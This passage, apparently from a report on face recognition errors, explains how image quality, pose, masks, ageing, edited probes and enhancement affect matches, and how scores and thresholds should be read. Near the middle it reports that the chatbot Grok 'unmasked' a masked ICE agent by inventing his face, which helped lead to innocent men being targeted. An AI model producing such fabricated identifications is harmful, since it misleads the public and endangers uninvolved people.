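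Poor images are fairly common in galleries, which can contain scans of old prints, small pictures copied from websites, or stills of unidentified suspects. Pangelinan, King and Bowyer studied this situation in *When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality*, a paper listed in CVF's *5th Workshop on Image/Video/Audio Quality Assessment in Computer Vision* (2026). Its subtitle gives the result as decreasing accuracy and increasing demographic disparities. Citing that paper and two earlier ones together, Pangelinan and colleagues report false positive identification rates upwards of 20% when the probe, the gallery or both are poor, for systems that are nearly perfect on good photographs. The figure doesn't separate the three cases, so it can't be used to work out how much of the error comes from the gallery.

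### How many pixels does a camera put on a face?

The usual measure of resolution is the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. This is better than the size of the whole image because a face can fill a small image or occupy a corner of a large one. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) cites US forensic guidance that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and that 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions. The mugshots in the MORPH dataset have about 101 pixels between the eyes.

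A little geometry gives the figure for any camera. Adult eyes are about 6.3 cm apart, so:

pixels between the eyes = image width in pixels × 0.063 ÷ width of the scene in metres

The scene width is measured at the face's distance from the camera. For a lens with a 90° view, it is twice that distance. These results are for someone in the middle of the picture who is looking at the camera.

| Distance to the face | Full HD camera, 90° view | 4K camera, 90° view | Full HD camera, 30° view |
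|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 30 | 60 | 113 |
| 5 m | 12 | 24 | 45 |
| 10 m | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| 20 m | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Ordinary cameras record faces as small as those in the laboratory tests. A wide-angle HD camera, the sort that covers a whole shop floor, captures 64 pixels between the eyes only if the face is less than a metre away. By Pangelinan and colleagues' conversion, a face of 18 × 18 pixels has about 6 pixels between the eyes, and one of 14 × 14 has about 5. At the same ratio, the 28 × 28 probes that failed for more than one woman in ten have 9 or 10, which the wide-angle camera records at six or seven metres.

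The table is also optimistic, because a pixel count measures how finely the camera samples the scene, not how much detail reaches the camera. Enlarging a blurred face to 200 pixels between the eyes adds no detail, and the detail that enhancement software adds is a guess.

Motion blur depends on how long the shutter stays open. Someone walking across the picture at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 cm in a fiftieth of a second, almost half the distance between the eyes. At that exposure, a 4K camera records the same blur as an HD camera, spread over more pixels. An exposure of a five-hundredth of a second reduces the movement to under 3 mm but needs ten times as much light, which usually isn't available at night.

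Compression discards fine detail to save space. Video software typically divides each frame into blocks and stores many frames only as changes from others, so at low data rates a cheek can turn into a flat patch with hard edges that aren't in the real face. The best figures on this are second-hand, from a blog post by InsightFace, a company that sells software. Summarising a benchmark, the post reports that several common compression methods preserve identity at about 1,000 bytes per face but fail badly at 512. An uncompressed colour picture of 112 × 112 pixels takes about 37,600 bytes, so a face can be compressed a great deal before its identity is lost, but the failure is again abrupt.

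An image may also lose detail more than once before police search with it. In a talk, King (2023) showed a case in which police had found a fake driving licence at the scene, scanned it, saved the scan as a PDF and taken the probe image from the PDF. The printed portrait had already lost detail before the scan, and scanning it and saving it as a PDF could have removed more.

Over long distances, pockets of warm and cool air bend light by slightly different amounts, so parts of the face blur and shift separately, and the distortion changes from frame to frame. A longer lens puts more pixels on the face but also magnifies the distortion. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether the person in a probe image was in the gallery at all by checking where the top candidate's other photographs ranked. They report that this remained viable with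 each kind of degradation, including simulated turbulence, blur, reduced resolution and sunglasses.

### Can software tell that an image is too poor?

Networks tend to give poor images shorter embeddings, so an embedding's length is a hint about image quality. Cosine similarity discards that hint because it divides by the lengths of both embeddings. In the three-person gallery at the start, the probe (1, 2, 2) scored 0.89 against Anna, and a probe of (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) would have scored the same.

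MagFace, from 2021, trains the network so that the length of an image's feature vector grows with the image's quality. AdaFace, from 2022, uses that length during training as a stand-in for quality, and puts less weight on difficult pictures when they may be unrecognizable. Length is a rough guide, because it follows general sharpness and lighting more closely than whether a matcher can use the picture. Newer training methods therefore add another measure, which compares how close an image is to its own identity with how close it is to the nearest other identity.

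Deng and colleagues used distance from the unrecognisable group instead. Their score is 1 minus the cosine between an image and the centre of that group, and the system labels any image below 0.60 "unsure". In the earlier example, the sharp image of Dora would score 1 and the badly blurred one 0.2, so the system would not compare the blurred one with anyone. On a public benchmark, treating every unsure pair as a non-match cut the error rate by 58% with the FMR held at 1 in 100,000. This is probably because pairs of poor images of different people had been among those with the highest match scores. Removing them allows a lower threshold, so more true pairs pass.

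The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 lists quality checks for face photographs that will go into passports and border databases. OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality) is free software that implements them. Some of its measures, such as blur, exposure and the distance between the eyes, matter in any photograph. Others, such as an even background, matter for a passport but hardly at all for a surveillance still. OFIQ also derives one overall score from the length of a MagFace embedding.

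NIST tests the individual checks by running the software on photographs with known defects and seeing how accurately it measures them (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*). Every entry had some success, but the results varied with the pictures. One OFIQ entry misjudged how far a head was turned to the side by 3.6° on average in one set and by 13.8° in another. Even a correct measurement of a defect does not by itself predict that a match will fail.

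A separate NIST track tests how well an overall quality score predicts false non-matches, which are comparisons of two pictures of the same person that fall below the threshold. The usual method is to remove the images with the lowest quality scores and see how quickly the failure rate drops. If 2% of comparisons fail, a perfect score would remove all the failures by rejecting the worst 2%, while a useless one would leave the rate at 2% however many images it rejected.

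Real scores fall in between, partly because a failure depends on two pictures and the score describes only one. Two excellent portraits taken 18 years apart may fail to match. Failure also depends on the matcher. *TransFIRA* (2026) learns quality from the particular network in use, based on the observation that conventional measures of visual quality fail to predict which faces that network can recognise.

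NIST's track tests whether quality scores predict misses, so a good result there doesn't show that they can predict false positives. They probably can't do so reliably. A sharp, well-lit probe will get an excellent score even if the gallery contains the person's twin or a close lookalike instead of the person. Checking the probe's quality also doesn't detect a blurred photograph in the gallery.

Quality checks are therefore most useful before a search, when a low score is a good reason not to run it.

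## What do unusual angles, covered faces and edited images do to a face match?

A sharp photograph can still show too little of the face if the head is turned away or a mask hides half the face. The gallery photograph it is compared with may also be fifteen years old. Investigators sometimes edit the image they are searching with, by hand or with software that fills in missing detail.

Three angles describe the position of a head: yaw (a turn to the left or right), pitch (a nod up or down) and roll (a tilt towards one shoulder). Grother describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition should work. His example allows 5° of yaw or pitch either way and 8° of roll. People walking past a shop camera usually exceed those limits, unlike people looking into a passport camera.

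### Why is a profile hard to match with a portrait?

If the head were an upright cylinder with the nose at 0°, a camera in front would see the surface from −90° to 90°, and a camera at the person's side would see it from 0° to 180°. The two pictures would share only the surface from 0° to 90°, which is half of what each one shows.

Even the part of the face visible in both a frontal photo and a profile looks different in each. An eye 30° around the head from the nose appears at 87% of its full width from the front and 50% from the side. The profile also shows the outline of the forehead, nose and chin, which a frontal photo shows only through shading.

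A portrait and a profile show different parts of the face, so a network can't match them by comparing the same patches of pixels. Its training photographs show each person from many angles, so it tends to learn features that change little as the head turns, and statistical links between front and side views, such as the shading in a portrait that often goes with a certain shape of nose in profile. According to Grother and colleagues, researchers first trained networks for this on many pictures of about 10,000 people, and later on about 10 million people. A link that holds for most people will still be wrong for some, so a profile gives weaker evidence of identity even when the network handles it well.

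In its 2019 tests, NIST searched about 200,000 side-view photographs against frontal mugshots. A few algorithms were nearly as accurate on these as the best software of about 2010 had been on frontal photographs. Error rates on frontal mugshots had since fallen about a hundredfold, to near 0.1%, so these few algorithms seem to have missed very roughly one profile in ten. Grother and colleagues gave the same assessment in 2021, and reported that algorithms' miss rates within a single scenario could range from a few tenths of a percent to over 50%.

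By April 2023, 45 of 105 algorithms could find more than 99% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots when the search photos were frontal and the threshold was set for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3%. When the search photos were 90° profiles, only three algorithms found more than 90%, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

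Later evidence suggests further improvement, but little of it gives an error rate for full profiles. The vendor ROC (2025), formerly Rank One, claims the second-lowest error rate among Western companies in NIST's profile searches but does not give the rate. In Grother's searches for his own portrait, the largest head turn he showed as a success was 60° for algorithms from about 2023 and 90° for those from 2026. Three other pictures of him were still difficult in 2026. One came first with a weak score, one reached only rank 15 with a single Chinese algorithm, and one did not appear in the top 50. These few photographs of one man show what the software can do, but not how often it does it.

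NIST's video tests give percentages for people who aren't posing, though not for profiles alone. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best miss rates of 2015 with those of 2024 on the same footage:

| Setting | People in the gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
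| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the threshold allowed one false positive in the boarding gate footage and 200 in the arena footage. The best software missed a fifth of the people in the journalism videos, even with fewer than a thousand people in the gallery. Hom and colleagues attribute this to heads turned far to the side and to gallery images that were also unposed.

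Video also has an advantage over a single still, because a person who is walking may face the camera for a moment and the software can pick that frame. If the original footage exists, it is worth checking for a better frame before searching with a profile view.

Grother shows that in one-to-one comparisons, both false matches and missed matches become more common as the head turns to the side. The reason is probably similar to the one for badly blurred faces. If a network extracts less about identity from side views, it may represent different people's profiles similarly because they are all profiles.

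In a search with a profile photo, this would favour a stranger whose gallery picture is also a profile over the right person's frontal portrait. Profile pictures do get into galleries. NIST had to remove images from its own frontal mugshot tests. These were mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the person.

### Cameras above the head

A steep view from above makes the forehead look larger and hides the jaw. The brow can cover part of the eyes, and the nose can cover the upper lip.

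Suppose a camera hangs 3 m above the floor and films a face at a height of 1.6 m. The downward angle depends on the horizontal distance d between them:

angle = arctan(1.4 m ÷ d)

The camera's downward angle to the face is 35° at 2 m and 16° at 5 m, and falls to 5° only at 16 m. With the wide-angle HD camera from the earlier table, the eyes are about 25 pixels apart at 2 m but fewer than 4 at 16 m. The camera therefore can't capture a face at a good angle and with enough pixels at the same distance. Mounting the camera lower or using a longer lens would help.

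In 2021 Grother and colleagues tested photographs from traveller kiosks that resemble cash machines. Even the more accurate algorithms often missed more than 20% of people, partly because people's heads were tilted steeply down and the edge of the picture cut off part of the face. Cameras can cause more errors than algorithms in such settings. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that camera systems caused about 97% of the errors in a 2022 US Department of Homeland Security test in which volunteers walked past cameras in small groups.

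Pitch has become less of an obstacle too. One of the photographs that matched Grother's portrait in 2026 has a pitch of 55°. NIST's newest video tests include cameras on poles and drones, and Hom and colleagues stress that results on such difficult footage differ greatly between algorithms. You can't infer much from one vendor's impressive result about how well the software a police force bought five years ago would perform.

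### Masks, sunglasses and hats

A surgical mask hides the nose, mouth and chin. This leaves the network only the eyes, brows and any visible forehead to use, although it may have been trained to rely on the whole face.

The pandemic led NIST to test masked faces at scale in one-to-one comparisons. According to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*, masks still reduced accuracy significantly in December 2020, but error rates had fallen by about a quarter on average since developers began training for masks. The Department of Homeland Security tested 50 combinations of cameras and algorithms in 2021 and found that 26 correctly identified over 99% of the submitted images when people were unmasked, but only three did when people wore masks.

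These results measure misses, but a mask can also cause false matches, because people who differ mainly around the mouth and jaw look more alike when those areas are covered. Apple warns that a mask makes Face ID even more likely to falsely match twins and similar-looking siblings. The same could be true of unrelated look-alikes.

Sunglasses hide the eyes and often the brows, but they don't always prevent a match. Algorithms from about 2023 matched Grother's portrait with several photographs, including one of him in sunglasses. A hat usually hides less, mainly the hairline and forehead, but its brim may block a ceiling camera's view of most of the face. Combinations are worse because each covering hides features the network could have used to make up for those hidden by the other. Someone in a mask and sunglasses shows little more than forehead, cheeks and ears.

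### Ageing and injury

Ageing changes a face's appearance, even if the whole face is visible in both pictures. NIST's 2019 report shows how the form of the error depends on the threshold. As described earlier, a Microsoft algorithm seldom put the wrong person first, even after 18 years. But with a threshold that allowed one false positive per 1,000 non-mated searches, it missed 2.7% of people when the photographs were up to two years apart and 25.9% when they were 14 to 18 years apart. So after the longest interval, roughly a quarter of searches would have put the right person first on an investigator's list without setting off an alert.

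An NEC algorithm missed 2.7% at the same threshold after 14 to 18 years, while one from Cogent missed 42.1%. In their 2021 update, Grother and colleagues found that for every algorithm they compared, up to 18 years of ageing raised the miss rate considerably more than a gallery of up to 12 million people did.

Newer algorithms tolerate ageing better. Grother compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave them a score that about half of all pairs of strangers would reach, and one from NEC gave a score that 1 in 500 would reach. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million would reach.

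Faces photographed while they were still growing remain hard to match later. A Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photograph was taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. A ten-year gap matters much less for a 40-year-old.

Injury is harder to assess. Grother and colleagues found bruised and bandaged faces among the few remaining misses in their best results of 2019. The lowest miss rate in that report corresponds to 58 failures in 154,549 searches, so injuries caused at most 1 miss in about 2,700 searches there. Because nearly everyone in those mugshots was uninjured, this figure doesn't show how often the software would miss someone with a swollen eye and a broken nose.

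Swelling and bandages should lower the match score against the person's own earlier photograph. As with blur, a system with a threshold will probably miss the person, while one without a threshold will probably rank a stranger first.

### What if the probe isn't a photograph of the suspect?

*Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, documents what some American police departments fed into face search. In one case from 2017, a camera filmed a man apparently stealing beer from a New York pharmacy. Police searched with a still from the footage, but it was too poor to give useful results. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with a good photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked a candidate from the results, and officers later arrested him. In another case, they used a picture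 of a New York Knicks basketball player.

A search with a stand-in finds people who look like the stand-in, but they may not look like the suspect. Suppose the suspect's embedding has a cosine of 0.70 with the stand-in's, and the stand-in's has a cosine of 0.70 with a candidate's. The cosine between suspect and candidate can then be anything from −0.02 to 1. If the two resemblances are unrelated, it will be around 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The software doesn't calculate this number and reports only the 0.70 between stand-in and candidate. The investigator sees a sharp probe next to a sharp gallery photograph, and the two really do look alike.

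Sketches lose information in other ways. A witness remembers a face imperfectly and describes it in words, which an artist or a computer program turns into a drawing. The drawing then goes to a network trained on photographs. Garvie cites research in which the right person appeared among the top 200 candidates in only about one in twenty sketch searches. When that person isn't on the list, several of the 200 strangers are still likely to fit the drawing, because it lacks the details that would rule them out.

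Garvie also describes how New York police edited photographs. They replaced an open mouth with closed lips from a picture of a model, pasted in open eyes, and mirrored the visible half of a face to fill in the missing half. Each edit makes the image look more like a standard portrait. But a network calculates its embedding from the whole square and cannot give less weight to the edited parts, so the model's lips affect the score just as the suspect's own features do.

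Mirroring one half of a suspect's face can distort it, even though nothing is added from anyone else's face. Faces aren't symmetrical, and if the head is turned even slightly, copying one half makes the face too wide or too narrow. A scar or drooping eyelid on the copied side will also appear on the other.

New York police combined photographs of two people into one probe. In the example with Dora and Emil, an embedding halfway between their sharp photographs, (0.5, 0.5, 0), has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so both would clear a threshold of 0.62. Real networks don't place a blended photograph exactly in the middle, but passport fraudsters use the same effect to create false matches. Grother describes how someone can apply for a passport with a morph, an image that merges the applicant's face with an accomplice's, so that either of them can match the document. Software that checks a single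 image for morphing can work well on the kinds of morph in its training data, but does not generalise to new ones. Comparing the suspect image with a live photograph is more reliable.

### Why does enhancement invent a face?

Shrinking a photograph replaces several pixels with their average. If four pixels become one with a brightness of 100, the originals could all have been 100, or they could have been 180, 20, 180 and 20, and there is no way to tell which from the small image.

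Super-resolution software enlarges a picture by filling in detail that was common in its training images. To enlarge a face from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128 pixels, it has to produce 64 pixels for each original one. It can guess fairly well that an eyelid has eyelashes, because nearly everyone has them. It has much less information about the eyelid's exact shape, which a face match needs.

Older programs that minimise the average error tend to produce smooth, rather blurry faces, because an average of many possible faces is unlikely to be far wrong. Generative programs produce one plausible face in sharp detail. The result looks better but can be more misleading, because people can more easily mistake a wrong nose for evidence when it is sharp.

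PULSE is an early example of the generative kind. Menon, Damian and colleagues at Duke University (2020) built it to search the faces that a generative network can produce for one that matches the input when shrunk. It can turn a 16 × 16 pixel image into a 1,024 × 1,024 one, which is 4,096 output pixels for each input pixel. Soon after its release, people gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and it returned the face of a white man. That face was close to the input when shrunk, so it met the program's criterion for a match. The developers warned that the faces were imaginary and could not be used to identify anyone.

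A face invented by image enhancement can still get a high-scoring match. Like any other face, it has a closest match among 12 million people, and that person may have no connection to the one in the original picture. The enhanced image may also pass a quality check that would have rejected the original.

### Does enhancement ever help recognition?

Enhancing a poor face image before matching can improve the result. Most recognition networks learn mainly from clear faces, so they may handle a cleaned-up probe image better even if some of the added detail is wrong. Cheng, Zhu and Gong (2018), in *Low-Resolution Face Recognition*, trained an enhancement network and a recognition network together and improved results on TinyFace, a collection of naturally small faces. Joint training teaches the enhancer to keep different people distinguishable, while ordinary enhancers are trained only to produce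 good pictures.

Grm, Özata and colleagues, whose comparison came up earlier, tested surveillance and drone images. When the probes were relatively good, both enhancing them and degrading the gallery images gave the best overall results. When the probes were poor, which is when an investigator would most want to enhance them, degrading the gallery alone worked better.

Combining several frames of a video, however, can add real detail, because each frame samples the face at slightly different points. NIST's video evaluation lets developers restore or combine frames inside their software. NIST then scores the whole system on misses and false positives, so a restoration method that sharpens faces but makes the software mistake one person for another doesn't improve the score.

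Tests that report only hit rates on mated searches don't show whether an enhanced probe is safe. A method might raise the hit rate from 40% to 50% but also give strangers higher scores when the person isn't in the gallery. Testing for this requires non-mated searches with both the original and the enhanced probes, at the same threshold. Until a police force has such results for its own software, it makes sense to treat a candidate who appears only after enhancement as a much weaker lead than one who also ranks high with the original.

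### The "unmasked" agent in Minneapolis

Chatbots have made this kind of editing available to anyone. On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" him, and a picture of a bare-faced man spread with a name, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). At least two men with that name who had nothing to do with the shooting became targets of public anger.

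PolitiFact (2026) noted that one of them, a gun shop owner in Missouri, resembled the man in the AI-generated images. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* reports that the local newspaper later identified the agent as someone else, whose face did not match the generated one.

NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from, including whether anyone got it from a face search. The resemblance may have made an existing rumour more believable. Either way, the picture could not have confirmed the name, because the mask hid the lower half of the agent's face and Grok made that half up. The digital forensics researcher Hany Farid told NPR that an enhanced image may be clear yet "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification".

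Later that month, people shared an AI-enhanced still of the shooting of Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) points out that one agent's head is missing and that a leg has merged with a gun on the ground. Viewers can spot such errors without seeing the original, but they can't tell when the AI has given a stranger the wrong mouth.

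## Can the similarity score tell a true match from a false one?

Face search software usually shows a similarity score beside each candidate, and some products print it as a percentage. Police in Florida had a "93 per cent match" when they wrongfully arrested Robert Dillon. That figure is not the chance that the two photographs show the same man, though many people would read it that way. How a score relates to the chance of being right depends on the software, the quality of both photographs and the size of the gallery.

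### What does a percentage on a match mean?

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says its Rekognition software scores the similarity of two faces from 0 (very low) to 100 (very high). The customer decides whether the faces match by setting a threshold, looking at the pictures, or both. But AWS's technical documentation calls the threshold a "minimum confidence level" and gives its default as 80%, and a customer could easily mistake that figure for a probability.

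The laboratory iBeta tested Rekognition on sharp, well-lit pictures with a threshold of 95. In the worst of six demographic groups, only about one in 830,000 pairs of different people scored 95 or higher. A threshold of 95 therefore doesn't mean a 5% error rate.

Amazon's advice on thresholds has varied. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson who called 80% acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs but recommended at least 95% for law enforcement. An Amazon manager recommended 99% in a blog post. By October 2024, the company had a moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face matching in criminal investigations.

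Scores from different products aren't comparable either. A 2024 Idemia algorithm gave the two pictures of John Lennon a score of 6,803.72, and a 2025 Paravision algorithm gave them 0.4118. Grother counts both as strong matches. A 2014 NEC algorithm gave the same pair 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but a failed match on NEC's scale. An update can also change a single product's scores, which is one reason AWS advises customers to retest Rekognition periodically.

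The biometrics company Aware uses a scale with a stated meaning. Aware's *Comparison Scores* defines the score through the false match rate (FMR):

score = −log₁₀(FMR)

On Aware's scale, a score of 4 means that 1 in 10,000 comparisons of different people would score at least that high, and a score of 6 means 1 in a million. For searches, Aware subtracts the base-10 logarithm of the gallery size. A score of 8 in a gallery of one million becomes 8 − 6 = 2, so about 1 in 100 searches for people who aren't in the gallery would return a candidate scoring at least that high.

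A score tied to a false match rate (FMR) is more informative than a percentage, but still easy to misread. The 1 in 100 is the share of non-mated searches that produce such a score, although Aware presents it as the probability that an accepted match is false. Aware does point out that the score is defined only by false matches and doesn't show how often true pairs fail. The company fitted the scale to its own test data, so the FMR may be wrong for other kinds of photographs.

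### Why does image quality change the meaning of a score?

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) say in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* that face recognition algorithms aren't built to rule people out, because a low score can also come from a poor photograph. In their tests, at least 10% of the images were poor or showed a face that had aged a lot since the gallery photograph. Searches with these images often found the right person, but the score could equally have belonged to a false positive.

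High scores can also have misleading causes. The same NIST report mentions strangers who match because they wear similar thick-framed glasses or their hair covers their faces in a similar pattern. Grother's 2026 slides show a low-resolution comparison, with a face of 32 × 24 pixels, in which two different people get a high score.

If the images change but the threshold stays fixed, both error rates generally change. An operator could in principle choose a new threshold for each kind of image. In July 2026, Pangelinan and colleagues tested how far the threshold would have to move and how much moving it would help.

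### How far does the best threshold move?

The researchers used mugshots of 12,926 Black men from the MORPH collection. For 2,123 of the men, they used the most recent photograph as the probe. They built nine galleries. Four held all the men, with one to four photographs of each, and five held 2,500 to 12,500 men, with two photographs of each. The probes came in four qualities: the original, a moderately blurred version, and versions reduced to 18 × 18 and 14 × 14 pixels. This gave 36 combinations of gallery and probe quality.

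The researchers ran searches for both enrolled men, who had at least one photograph in the gallery, and non-enrolled men, who had none. For each combination, they found the threshold at which the share of enrolled men wrongly rejected equaled the share of non-enrolled men wrongly accepted.

With the original probes and two gallery photographs per man, that threshold was 0.495. Across all nine galleries, the best thresholds ranged from 0.455 to 0.519 for the original probes, but from 0.296 to 0.333 for the 14 × 14 pixel probes. A score of 0.40 would therefore count as a match for a 14 × 14 pixel probe but not for an original one, whichever gallery was used.

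Gallery size mattered less. Enlarging the gallery from 2,500 men to 12,500 raised the best threshold for the worst probes from 0.296 to 0.322. Adding more photographs of each man also raised it.

The researchers compared three ways to decide whether to accept the top candidate. One keeps the threshold at 0.495. Another uses the best threshold for each combination, which no police force could do, because finding it requires knowing which probes show enrolled people. The alternative they propose, called 1-consistency, has no threshold. It runs the search with ten matchers and accepts the top candidate only if all ten put the same person first. Here are the results for the gallery with all the men and two photographs of each:

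| Probe | Who was searched for | Accepted at fixed threshold | Accepted at re-tuned threshold | Accepted when all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Enrolled | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Original | Not enrolled | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| Moderate blur | Enrolled | 33.0% | 91.1% | 86.3% |
| Moderate blur | Not enrolled | 0% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Enrolled | 33.0% | 89.5% | 84.2% |
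| 18 × 18 pixels | Not enrolled | 0% | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Enrolled | 0.9% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Not enrolled | 0% | 34.9% | 1.6% |

The fixed threshold fails safely. At the worst quality, it rejected nearly every enrolled man, but the few names it accepted were right. However, an investigator who gets nothing from a search has a reason to lower the threshold. The re-tuned column shows the best result any threshold could give with the two kinds of error in balance.

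That best result includes another error, which the table doesn't show. When a 14 × 14 pixel probe of an enrolled man passed the re-tuned threshold, the search returned the right man only 66% to 84% of the time, depending on the gallery. In the other cases, it correctly accepted him as enrolled but matched him to someone else.

### Is it better to ask whether several matchers agree?

1-consistency assumes that separately trained networks make different mistakes. They should all rank the right person's photograph first if he is in the gallery, but each may pick a different stranger if he isn't. With the original probes, the ten matchers' top results included an average of one person when the man was enrolled and about four when he wasn't.

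When all ten matchers agreed on an enrolled man, the name was right 97% to 100% of the time, even at the worst quality. But they seldom agreed on poor probes. At 14 × 14 pixels, the method accepted only 28% to 46% of enrolled men, depending on the gallery.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 searches for enrolled men and 1,000 for men who aren't enrolled, all with probes of 14 × 14 pixels and the gallery from the table. The re-tuned threshold accepts 644 + 349 = 993 candidates, and between 425 and 541 of them are the right man, so roughly half the names are wrong. Agreement accepts 330 + 16 = 346 candidates, and between 320 and 327 are right. The fixed threshold accepts nine, all of them right. If fewer of the searches were for enrolled men, a larger share of the names accepted by either agreement or the re-tuned threshold would be wrong.

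For degraded probes, agreement and the re-tuned threshold never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points in overall accuracy, which counts both groups equally. Agreement produces fewer false positives but more misses, so the total number of mistakes is about the same. It doesn't require knowing in advance how poor the probe will be.

On good photographs, the threshold is clearly better than agreement among matchers. All ten matchers agreed on the same wrong man in 6% to 8% of searches for men who weren't enrolled, while the threshold accepted a wrong man in at most 0.5%. A true look-alike resembles the probe for every matcher, and a sharp picture makes the resemblance easier to detect. Adding matchers reduces false agreement but doesn't eliminate it. In the gallery with one photograph per man, two matchers agreed on a wrong man in 35% of searches for unenrolled men, four in about 15%,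 and ten in 6%.

Close relatives are probably the worst case for this method. Ten matchers could all agree on a woman's sister, as the algorithms did in the trial described earlier, although a threshold could have rejected her. Agreement also doesn't help detect a wrong probe. If the probe is a photo of Woody Harrelson instead of the suspect, ten matchers might well agree on the man who looks most like Harrelson.

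Disagreement among the matchers is also weaker evidence than it seems. The ten matchers named 3.9 to 4.4 people on average when given good probes of men who weren't enrolled, and 2.5 to 3.6 when given the worst probes of men who were. A search that returns three or four names could therefore come from a poor photograph of someone in the gallery or a good photograph of someone who isn't.

Pangelinan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their experiment. The blur and low resolution were artificial, and the men faced the camera in good light. The ten matchers were all copies of AdaFace with the same design and training photographs, and differed only in the random numbers from which training started. More varied matchers might agree less often on wrong people, or on right ones. All the probes and gallery photographs were of Black men, so the results don't show whether the method works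 equally well for women or other groups.

Gallery size is the most serious of these limits for police use. The largest gallery held about 52,000 images, while NIST's tests use about 26 million. A larger gallery is more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles the person being searched for, so all ten matchers may agree on a wrong person more often, though nobody has measured how much more often.

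### Where do the candidate's other photographs rank?

A related method needs only one matcher but several gallery photographs of the candidate. Bhatta, Dhakal, King and Bowyer reasoned that a stranger may rank first because one photograph happens to share the probe's expression, beard or lighting. The stranger's other photographs are less likely to share that feature, so they should rank much lower, while all of the right person's photographs should rank near the top.

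In the main experiments, the gallery held four photographs of each person. After each search, the researchers noted where the top candidate's other three photographs ranked. Ranks of 2, 3 and 5 would suggest a true match, and ranks of 40, 300 and 1,200 a false one. The researchers then trained a small neural network on searches with known answers to tell the two patterns apart. Half of those searches were non-mated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

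With AdaFace as the matcher, the network was right in 97.7% of searches for African American men using the original probes, 97.4% using blurred ones, 97.5% using probes with simulated air turbulence and 93.3% using probes of 28 × 28 pixels. In a smaller collection of white men and women, it was right about 95% of the time when the probe showed someone in sunglasses. The method depends on a good matcher. With FaceNet, an older matcher, accuracy at 28 × 28 pixels was between 50% and 54%, so the ranks were nearly useless.

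The researchers report that a score threshold was right in only about 71% of searches, even with good probes. That comparison exaggerates the rank-based method's advantage, because they set the threshold so high that only 1 in 10,000 searches would return a false positive. Pangelinan and colleagues instead balanced the two kinds of error, and their threshold reached 99.8% with good photographs from the same collection. A system called CAFace, which merges a person's gallery photographs before comparing them with the probe, was right in 93.5% of searches at 28 × 28 pixels, slightly more than the rank-based method.

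For the rank method, the researchers trained a separate network for each demographic group and each kind of damage to the probe. An operator would therefore have to know which network to use, just as they would have to know which re-tuned threshold to use.

Many people in a police gallery don't have enough photographs either. The method can work with two photographs, but the published accuracy figures come from people with four. Grother and colleagues report that, of the 1.6 million Americans in a mugshot collection NIST used in its 2014 tests, 80% had only one photograph and about 2.5% had four or more.

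### How do forensic scientists turn a score into evidence?

All these methods end in a yes or no, which discards information. A score just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. Forensic scientists instead calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the photographs show the same person ÷ probability of this score if they show different people

A likelihood ratio of 100 means the score is 100 times as likely for the same person as for different people. A ratio of 1 means the score is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against a match. *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), a work on forensic uses of face images, describes the ratio as a transparent and testable way to state the value of a match for a court. The ratio isn't the probability that the match is right, which also depends on the base rate.

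To calculate it, a laboratory collects pairs of photographs known to show either the same person or two different people. It runs the same software on every pair and works out how often each score occurs in each set. Aware's scale provides only half of this information because it is based only on pairs of different people. A score that is rare among those pairs but equally rare among true pairs does not help tell a true match from a false one.

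Rough likelihood ratios can be calculated from any test that reports misses and false positives at several thresholds. NIST points out that they are the slope of the curve that plots one error rate against the other. In the figures given at the start for the Cognitec software in the UK's Police National Database, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 reduced misses from 26 to 10 per 1,000 mated searches, so in 16 of every 1,000 the right person scored between those values. False positives rose from 2 to 27 per 1,000 non-mated searches, so in 25 of every 1,000 the highest-scoring stranger fell in the same range. The likelihood ratio for a score in that range is therefore 16 ÷ 25, or about 0.6.

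| Score of the top candidate | Right person, per 1,000 mated searches | Best stranger, per 1,000 non-mated searches | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or higher | 919 | 0 | too high to calculate |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 55 | 2 | about 28 |
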